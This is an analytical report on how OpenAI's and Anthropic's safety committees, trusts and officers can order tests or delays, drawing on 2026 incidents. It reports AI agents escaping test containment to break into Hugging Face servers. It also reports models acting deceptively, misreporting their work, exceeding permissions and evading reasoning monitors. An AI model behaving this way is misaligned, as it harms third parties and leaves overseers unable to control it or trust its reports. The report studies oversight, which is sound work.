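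Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, so his appointment seems to meet another condition of the agreements, that within a year at least one director besides the chair should serve only on the Foundation's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put his subjective estimate of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

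The members do this work part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has dedicated staff to help them oversee the company, although it has hired people to run its grant programmes. Four or five directors with other jobs can read a summary and ask good questions, but they would find it much harder to notice that a test was badly designed or omitted.

Neither the Preparedness Framework nor the California memorandum gives a Mission Advisory Council any part in testing, approving or delaying a model. Such a council could influence these decisions only by advising the people who make them.

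### Whether the committee can order a new test

The framework lets the committee require "reports and information" from management. On a narrow reading, this covers only what the company already knows, so management could comply in full by handing over every result it has and explaining that nobody has run the three-week test. On a broader reading, the committee may require whatever it needs for oversight, including a report on how the model performs against well-defended networks, which nobody could write without running the test. The phrase "as necessary to fulfill the Board's oversight role" gives the broader reading some support. Still, a right to information does not normally include a right to have someone create it, and a company that wanted to give its directors power over testing could easily have said so.

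The power to require mitigation measures doesn't clearly include tests either, because a test measures a risk rather than reducing it. Stress-testing a safeguard comes close to doing both, but testing what the model can do without safeguards does not.

In practice, the committee can more simply use its power to halt releases and hold a model back until it has seen the test results. Management must then either run the test or not launch, and will nearly always run the test. Kolter testified that requests for more data had delayed several models, which suggests that the committee already works this way.

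This method depends on management wanting something the committee can withhold, so it works well shortly before a launch and less well when a model is already in use inside the company or management has no plans to release it. The committee oversees model "development" as well as deployment, so its approval right may extend to internal use, but halting a release is the strongest measure named in the agreements. If the committee were worried about an unreleased model's activity on the company's own computers, it would have to base its case on the agreements' general wording.

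The full board has a clearer power to require testing, because it can "mandate a revised course of action", which is broad enough to include a test at any stage. The Foundation may also be able to arrange a test itself. Under the California memorandum, the company must give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge, including access to models, research and employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. OpenAI wrote this clause mainly to provide general support, and nobody seems to have used it to test a model, but its wording would cover a request for model access and a few engineers. Outside testers are also available. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, evaluate the company's models and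 safeguards.

### What happens to a rejected recommendation

The advisory group has no written right to take a rejected recommendation to the committee. Its advice goes to management, whose decision is final unless the directors choose to review it. Under the 2023 rules, the directors would have received the case automatically. Since 2025, a disagreement between the group and the chief executive need not reach the directors.

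A member of the group could try the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which is open to any employee who suspects a violation of the framework or has concerns about its implementation. OpenAI promises to track and investigate reports of noncompliance. But the framework allows the chief executive to reject a recommendation, so there may be no violation to report. The member would have to argue that the decision broke a substantive rule, such as the requirement for sufficient safeguards at the High level.

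An informal approach is more promising. The committee has regular contact with OpenAI's safety and security teams, and the framework does not forbid a member of the group from telling Kolter what happened. This can work very well if the people involved trust one another. It isn't an appeal, though, because the committee doesn't have to hear the case by a certain date or answer it, and the launch isn't put on hold. The member also has to bypass the person who decides whether to reappoint them.

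OpenAI could fix much of this by adding a short clause that requires management to send every rejected recommendation to the committee, with reasons, before the release goes ahead. The chief executive would still decide first, and in most cases the committee would probably read the reasons and let the decision stand.

### Who can overrule the committee

The framework is unclear here because OpenAI wrote it before the restructuring, and it refers to "the Board" when there are now two. The company's board should not be able to overrule the committee's decision to halt a release, because the committee belongs to the Foundation and its approval right would mean little if the company could ignore it.

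The Foundation's own board created the committee by resolution and could narrow its powers the same way, after notifying California's attorney general. The unpublished resolution of September 2024 determines whether the board can also override a single committee decision. If it can, OpenAI might not need to notify the attorney general, because overturning one decision does not obviously change the committee's authority.

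The company's directors could take part in an override of this kind because they also sit on the Foundation's board. Before Christiano's appointment, every Foundation director except Kolter served on both boards. They include Altman, who could vote on whether to uphold a halt to a launch he had approved, unless the Foundation's conflict-of-interest rules prevented it. The agreements require directors who serve on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties.

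No body inside OpenAI ranks above the Foundation's board. A nonprofit has no shareholders who could vote its directors out, and neither the framework nor the California memorandum provides for an appeal to an outside expert. The attorneys general and the courts can ask whether directors broke the agreements or neglected their duties to the charity. But they would have little basis for interfering if the board considered the evidence properly and then released the model against the committee's unanimous vote to wait.

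## How OpenAI's safety bodies figured in the disputes of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paused or held back work on its most capable models at least four times. It has said that its Safety and Security Committee oversaw a review and received briefings, but it has not publicly said that the committee or the Safety Advisory Group ordered any of the delays. The first pause came after OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during tests.

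### The warnings before the break-in

The two employees emailed their warnings. According to a New York Times report republished by DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

Times reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The claim that nothing followed relies on anonymous employees' accounts. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company took security concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them. That doesn't really answer the two employees, who had reported their concerns and were unhappy with the reply.

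The Times did not name the executives who replied. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved. There is no public sign that the warnings reached the advisory group or the committee. The Preparedness Framework does not clearly require an executive who rejects such a warning to pass it on.

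### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The models were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran them as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The test environment was supposed to have no open internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out through an internal service that supplied software packages, then searched Hugging Face for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

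OpenAI's staff had several chances to step in earlier. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After an outage in early July, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over the package service. The responders took the service offline and tightened its settings, and the tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until 19 July, six days after the main intrusion into Hugging Face.

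The leaders who handled the early July incident did not know about the message board that the other team had seen in May. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Since those leaders had not heard about the message board, a committee of part-time directors is unlikely to have heard about it either.

Even for a well-informed committee, the clearest power, halting a release, would have been of little use, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Ordering more tests would not have helped either, because the danger came from a safety test. A board would have needed the authority to stop a test or to insist on better containment before the test began.

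The committee's known role began after the break-in. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and wrote that it was imposing strict controls on its research systems, which would slow research somewhat. It also wrote that it was regularly briefing the committee on those controls. On 23 July Brockman avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). The next day OpenAI promised a thorough review overseen by the committee, and it later promised to take the completed review to both the committee and the advisory group.

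The committee could draw on outside reviews as well as management's account. The security company CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings, and in August the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published an independent report on the models' behaviour. The committee's conclusions do not appear to be public.

### Four weeks from suspicion to release

Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to release that summer, was not involved in the break-in. On 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model at this level can, for example, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The next day, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls,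 and that it had begun monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training and testing. These steps met much of what the two employees had wanted.

Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* that Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was "proud that we are erring on the side of caution". Constantin wondered whether the caution had come too late, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks.

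The company had also paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after the break-in, and it held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. It restarted a large run on 28 August, once new safety and security requirements were in place. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged the safeguards good enough for release. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, initially limiting the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

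OpenAI also introduced "blocking" alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend and must take place before any internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with the model, describes them. Such a rule can do part of a safety board's job, because internal use has to wait for the test whatever the schedule. But the rule offers little protection if the pass mark is too low, and whoever sets the pass mark can lower it.

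The evidence on whether four weeks was long enough is mixed. OpenAI's own results were encouraging. It built a simulated version of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with security systems nearby that a model could attack. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked them in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But on 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models and created fake identities to deceive software developers. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the model often appeared to know it was in a simulation, so its behaviour on real systems might differ. A safety board would still have wanted the institute's results before the launch. Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the advisory group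 or the committee asked to wait for more tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

In July, agents were on the internet for 11 days before OpenAI caught them. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a DNS flaw and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but stopping the run took about two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then paused training and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", Beaumont reported in the Associated Press article *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*.

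On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done. It also exceeded its permissions without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had to weigh the model's greater persistence at difficult tasks against the risk of unauthorised behaviour.

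OpenAI stopped a launch in September, which Beaumont reports was a response to security concerns voiced by its researchers. Earlier in the year two employees had objected, but the tests went on. Management's attitude had changed in between, at least in public, though the Preparedness Framework had not. By September Altman was calling for the whole industry to slow down. Staff may not get their way next time if their success depended on the chief executive agreeing with them.

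OpenAI announced the decision a day before its annual developer conference, and Jackson found users promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson credits OpenAI for the "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that no private company should be the one to make it.

GPT-6.1 Astra seems never to have reached the public, although OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol. According to Jackson, the company intended to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so GPT-6.2 Astra is probably a reworked relative of the model it held back. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by late November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares the new Astra's abilities and price with those of GPT-6 Astra.

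The blogger thezvi quotes the main safety findings from the model's system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons. It was also the first model OpenAI had released outside the company with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. It expanded its monitoring for unauthorised actions and adjusted the model's refusals after finding that users could talk the model out of them more easily.

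GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The omissions are awkward for OpenAI, which had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly over the way it reported its work. GPT-6.2 may still be a great improvement on GPT-6.1, but without a published comparison of the two, outsiders cannot tell whether the model got better or OpenAI lowered its standards. The committee could have asked for that comparison before the release, and may have done so.

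### Who made the decisions

| 2026 | Decision | Who publicly answered for it | Known part of the safety bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before July | Continue tests despite the emailed warnings | Unnamed executives | None |
| 27 June | Let ExploitGym continue | On-call response staff | None |
| July | Tighten controls after the break-in | OpenAI, as "we" | Regular briefings to the committee |
| 7 August | Pause Astra work that fell short of the new controls | OpenAI, as "we" | None |
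| 1–3 September | Release GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, as "we" | Not disclosed in the announcement of 1 September |
| Late September | Pause training of the most capable models | OpenAI | None |
| 28 September | Hold back GPT-6.1 Astra | Head of safety systems | None |
| By late November | Release GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI, as "we" | None |

The Preparedness Framework leaves release decisions to management, so management most likely made them. Jain was the spokesperson for the GPT-6.1 decision, but that doesn't show who made it. The framework doesn't name the advisory group's members, so Jain could have been speaking for the group, for management or for both.

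The committee is not publicly known to have ordered a test or a delay against management's wishes. The closest evidence is Zico Kolter's testimony that it had formally requested a delay twice. Those were requests rather than orders, and management may have agreed to both without much argument.

This silence is weak evidence that the committee has never used its power. OpenAI has not promised to disclose disagreements between its safety bodies and management. A veto also has much of its effect before anyone uses it. If management runs a test because the committee would otherwise block the launch, the public sees only that the launch came a few weeks later than it might have. The company would also rather present a delay as its own choice than as a defeat for its chief executive.

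Outsiders would see the same silence if the committee had never objected to anything. OpenAI could help them tell the difference by publishing each year how often the committee had asked for a test or a delay and how often management had disagreed. This would not reveal anything sensitive about a model. On joining the committee in September, Paul Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has so far given outsiders little to judge by that standard.

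### Three dismissals and a letter

In early October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Common Dreams. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that the company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an Associated Press report that month, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said in the same report that the company had objected to the manner of communication with METR.

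Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council the week after they lost their jobs. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, gave their version of events. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow the rules for an unprecedented investigation while the company was still writing them. Balesni, they said, had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring, had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. By their account, Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove the access when it was no longer needed, and had accidentally opened a sensitive message but reported it within minutes. All three denied leaking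 a story about new model designs to The Information, a technology news outlet.

They made three requests:

- OpenAI should keep a promise Altman had made on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
- It should not go ahead with developments that make its models harder to monitor. Monitoring depends heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.
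- It should publicly reaffirm that staff can raise concerns inside and outside the company, and set out clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations.

They also asked for the letter to circulate widely inside OpenAI. They did not ask for their jobs back.

None of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly. OpenAI has at least partly met the first request, since its pilot of embedded assessments, begun in November, includes METR. Altman had promised this before the dismissals, so the letter may not have influenced it. The trend on the second request has been unfavourable, given what OpenAI found about GPT-6.2 Astra and its monitors.

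The main question in the dispute is whether there were clear rules to break. OpenAI refers to "established" procedures, while the researchers describe policies that were still taking shape. Both could be partly right if the company had a general rule on confidentiality but nothing specific about working with METR on an urgent investigation. OpenAI has a fair reason to control what information is shared outside the company, because details of how its models broke into computer systems could help attackers. If safety staff decided for themselves what to share, management might also start telling them less. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as though OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers", but the researchers don't describe themselves that way and say they were doing their jobs.

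The committee is well placed to find out who is right. It can require reports from management, and it could ask for the findings of the internal investigation and interview the three researchers. There is no public sign that it has done so.

### Who brings the committee bad news

The answer matters to the committee because it can act only on what it knows, and much of that comes from management's briefings. In the earlier example of the coding model, a briefing would give the directors the model's score, just below the threshold. The engineer who ran the test might also know that the model had seemed to recognise the test, or that the team had dropped the hardest tasks to save time. Unless the engineer tells somebody, the directors would have no reason to ask for the three-week test.

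Such concerns often begin as suspicions that an employee cannot yet prove, and a frightened employee can easily keep them private. The dismissals could frighten staff into silence even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. As Korbak and colleagues put it, if conduct that was normal last month now leads to sudden dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". With clear written rules, OpenAI could enforce confidentiality and its staff would know what they could safely say. The committee could also meet safety staff regularly without management present, so that talking to a director did not mark anyone out as a troublemaker.

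David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports on its models, made a broader complaint after leaving the company. He described in The Atlantic a "broken" culture in which OpenAI moved from one launch to the next without enough care, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He wanted AI developers to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, which have several layers of protection so that a single human error does not lead to disaster. The advice on 27 June to let ExploitGym continue was such an error, and no second body reviewed it in time.

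Engadget reported no reply from OpenAI to Robinson. The closest thing to a reply is Pusateri's statement to the Times, which answered similar complaints about security. Pusateri said OpenAI had slowed some AI development, was strengthening security in research and testing, and recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

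## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The board of directors can overrule them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, appointed most of the directors. The trust can replace directors and ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, but it has no known power to order a safety test.

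### Who decides under the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has kept a public log of changes since. The current version appears to be 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026. It lightly revises version 3.0, a "comprehensive rewrite" that Anthropic issued on 24 February 2026.

Before the rewrite, the policy relied mainly on thresholds. For example, a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make a biological weapon needed a stronger set of safeguards called ASL-3. If the company could not put these in place immediately, the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required it to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg,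 that could mean weakening the model or postponing its release.

Version 3.0 gives more weight to two published documents. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out the company's safety goals, and a Risk Report estimates the risk from all its deployed models. Thresholds remain, but Anthropic had found them hard to apply. Two weeks before the rewrite, it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like", so it matters a great deal who makes such decisions.

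The rewrite does not seem to have changed who makes the final determination. The 2025 policy left it to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the 2026 change log lists no transfer to the directors or the trust. Version 3.2, of April 2026, did change who may check their work by authorising the trust to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. It also required Anthropic to brief the trust regularly.

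Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. This is useful if management is cautious, but it gives no one else a right to demand a pause.

The Responsible Scaling Officer does much of the work that OpenAI gives to its Safety Advisory Group, but is a single person who helps make the decision as well as advising on it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, took on the role in 2024, according to AI Productivity. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor.

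As a co-founder, Kaplan is harder to ignore than a member of a staff group whom management reappoints each year. Kaplan also owns a large stake in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists a holding of about 242 million shares at the end of September 2026, which would have been worth nearly $26 billion at the closing price on 30 November. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive to put profit first, but few people would choose a major shareholder as the independent check on a product launch.

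### A release, step by step

Anthropic's own staff test the model and write up the evidence. Under the 2025 policy, they wrote a report on the model's capabilities and, if it needed stronger safeguards, a second report on those safeguards. The Risk Report now covers the deployed models together, and the company can update it between editions when a new model changes the risk assessment. Version 3.3 refined the procedure for these updates.

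Colleagues and sometimes outside experts then comment. Under the 2025 policy, the two decision-makers were expected to seek these comments before making a high-stakes decision, but in ordinary cases the comments could come afterwards and inform later work.

The chief executive and the officer next decide whether the evidence is good enough and whether to go ahead. The officer's duties under the 2025 policy included approving training and deployment decisions, which suggests that both had to agree. The policy apparently had no rule for resolving disagreements between them. Its wording would have favored an officer who refused to sign, though the chief executive would still have been more senior.

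Under the same policy, the directors and the trust received the decision and the reports before the company moved forward, though the company did not need approval from either. This gave directors a chance to discuss the reports with each other first. OpenAI's framework has offered its directors less than this since 2025.

If the trust has concerns about what it reads, it can request an external review. It is unclear from Anthropic's log whether the company must grant the request or delay a release until the review is finished. The reviewers would examine a Risk Report rather than test a model. They might well conclude that an important test is missing, and a public finding to that effect would embarrass the company, but they could not order the test themselves.

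Suppose the coding model from the earlier example belongs to Anthropic, and the testing team asks on Monday for three weeks of testing with outside specialists. If the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both prefer to launch on Friday, the team can take no further step under the release procedure. If the officer sides with the team, the launch should wait, at least under the policy's 2025 wording.

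Infobae reports that in February 2025, members of Anthropic's safety team warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, competitors were rushing to release their own, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed, a decision he called "painful". After almost a week of testing, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

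The staff got their test because Amodei, the chief executive, agreed with them. The episode is good evidence about his priorities at the time and how readily safety staff could reach him, but much weaker evidence about the procedure, because nobody had to use it against him.

### How staff can report a breach

Under the 2025 version of the policy, employees who thought the company had broken it could anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer had to tell the directors promptly about any breach that posed a material risk. The company's reporting rules had to let employees take complaints about the officer's own conduct to one or more directors instead. The rules also had to protect employees from retaliation for reporting.

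Anthropic replaced these rules internally in February 2026 and posted the new version in March. According to Anthropic, the new version adds reporting channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal route could prove the more valuable change, because an employee who notices that a team dropped the hardest tasks from a test may not know whether that breaks a rule and may not want to accuse colleagues to find out.

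Anthropic disclosed earlier breaches in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal in each case. The second lapse was more serious, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities may place the model below a threshold it has actually crossed.

Reporting channels have the same limit at Anthropic as at OpenAI, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer probably break no rule if they weigh the evidence and decide against another test.

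### The trust and the directors it elects

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with backgrounds in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. They serve one-year terms, and existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company. When Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined the trust, Anthropic explained that trustees own no Anthropic shares and receive pay only for their time.

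The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health. Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, citing a background in law, governance and international affairs, but Cuéllar appears to have since left.

The trust's main power comes from a single share of a special class of stock, Class T. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that this stock lets the trustees elect a number of directors that was to grow over time. The share has no economic value to them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before listing its shares, states that the trust "generally" elects and removes a majority of the board.

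The trust cannot fill a majority of the board's seven seats alone. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust fills three seats alone and other shareholders fill three. The trust nominates the seventh director, who may hold the deciding vote, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that person's appointment or removal. The founders are expected to control the committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt from Nasdaq's usual requirement for independent directors on the committee because the trust controls the board, and that it has used the exemption to give a place to Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister.

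So the trust can count on three of the seven board votes, and on a fourth if the founders accept its candidate. Reports that it picks four directors, such as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), overstate its power.

The trust can stop company decisions only indirectly, although Bilanz also describes it as able to stop them. The prospectus gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out, and no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. To get a safety test that management had refused, the trustees would have to persuade directors to vote for it. If those directors declined, the trustees could replace them, but the new directors would need time to read the papers, and the test would still need a majority at the next meeting. Directors must also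 use their own judgement, so the trust cannot simply instruct them. This process could work in a dispute that lasts for months, but it would be of little use if a launch were days away.

The trustees may hear about some decisions in advance. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, reviews the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood before the listing. The certificate required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

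The board has its own safety and risk committee. The Standard names two members, Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, and loops infers that it also appointed Liddell. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he is presumably used to waiting for test results before a product is released. Neither man runs any part of Anthropic, which makes the committee more independent of management than the Responsible Scaling Officer. As with any committee under Delaware law, it can hold back a model only if the board has given it that power.

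Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, argues that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The trustees' backgrounds partly support this. A central banker and a global health leader know a lot about running institutions under pressure, but they would struggle to judge the quality of a test of hacking ability. Anthropic answers that it picks trustees for a range of expertise, and Shah has praised Bernanke for "independence, and sound judgment". The trustees also have the power to approve outside reviewers, so if they can't assess a Risk Report themselves, they can at least make sure that a capable and independent person does.

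### Who can change the trust

The founders hold a special share of their own through Founder LLC, a company whose first members are the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of every director whom the trust does not elect. A majority of the founders decides how to cast those votes. Ordinary investors have little influence over the trust or the founders, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's warning that its decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests".

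Shareholders have been able to alter the trust from the start. The 2023 design required the trustees' agreement for most changes, but Anthropic added what it called failsafe provisions because the arrangement was experimental. These let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement. The required majority was to rise as the trust gained more seats.

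*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had not published the trust's details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because a trust that a few big investors could override would be unlikely to defy them. Outsiders still could not settle the question in October 2026. The certificate of incorporation gave other shareholders no way to override the trust, so any such mechanism had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

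On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which carry votes only on a few specified matters. New investors who want faster releases therefore can't remove the trust by buying up shares, which was early critics' main worry.

It offers less protection against the founders, who include the chief executive and, if Kaplan still holds the post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust would be opposing them in a serious dispute over safety. The founders need the employees' support, which constrains them because many staff joined Anthropic for its approach to safety. But employees also tend to trust their founders, and many own shares. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave unless he came back.

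Anthropic says it allows such changes to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A permanent trust with bad trustees would also be a problem, since trustees choose their own successors. Anthropic has also arranged for the founders' special share to disappear once most of them have left. According to Mowshowitz, the trust will then run the company.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley quoted by Head Topics, thinks there are limits to how far the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on AI safety. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when serving the public becomes costly.

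### The delay of November 2026

In September, Amodei had argued for slowing the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer and that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment.

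No incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Amodei said the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory. He called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

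The company also adopted an experimental rule that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* says the rule is meant to slow automated research, which might otherwise speed up without supervision. Anthropic also said it had moved more than 100 employees from capabilities teams to safety and alignment, and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities.

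Anthropic took these costly steps on its own. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) cites them as first steps towards the legislation it proposes, and says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. An example is Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026.

Critics doubted the size of the delay and whether anyone could check it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The prospectus had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors, so the November announcement presented an already disclosed delay as leadership. Several models had come out in the meantime, two of them ten days before the share listing. Tech Trenches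 accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

Anthropic also decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research, which is probably the weakest part of the 14-day rule. Much research could plausibly count as either. For example, making a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful.

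Anthropic has partly addressed verification by starting to work with embedded evaluators, as OpenAI has. These evaluators could in principle see when a training run begins and what a new model is doing during its first two weeks. METR has already reviewed internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic's willingness to invite such a finding suggests that it wanted more than good publicity.

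Other critics want Anthropic to go much further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the essay a step in the right direction. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the group thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the strategy of leading the field to raise its standards. Competitors may copy Anthropic's speed as well as its precautions, and Mowshowitz considers even the best current precautions badly inadequate.

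### If management had refused to wait

If safety staff had asked for the same six weeks and Amodei had said no, the staff could not easily have reported a breach, because nothing Anthropic has disclosed suggests that its policy required the delay. If the current policy still gives the Responsible Scaling Officer the role of approving training runs, the officer might have withheld approval, but would have had to justify stopping a run that broke no rule.

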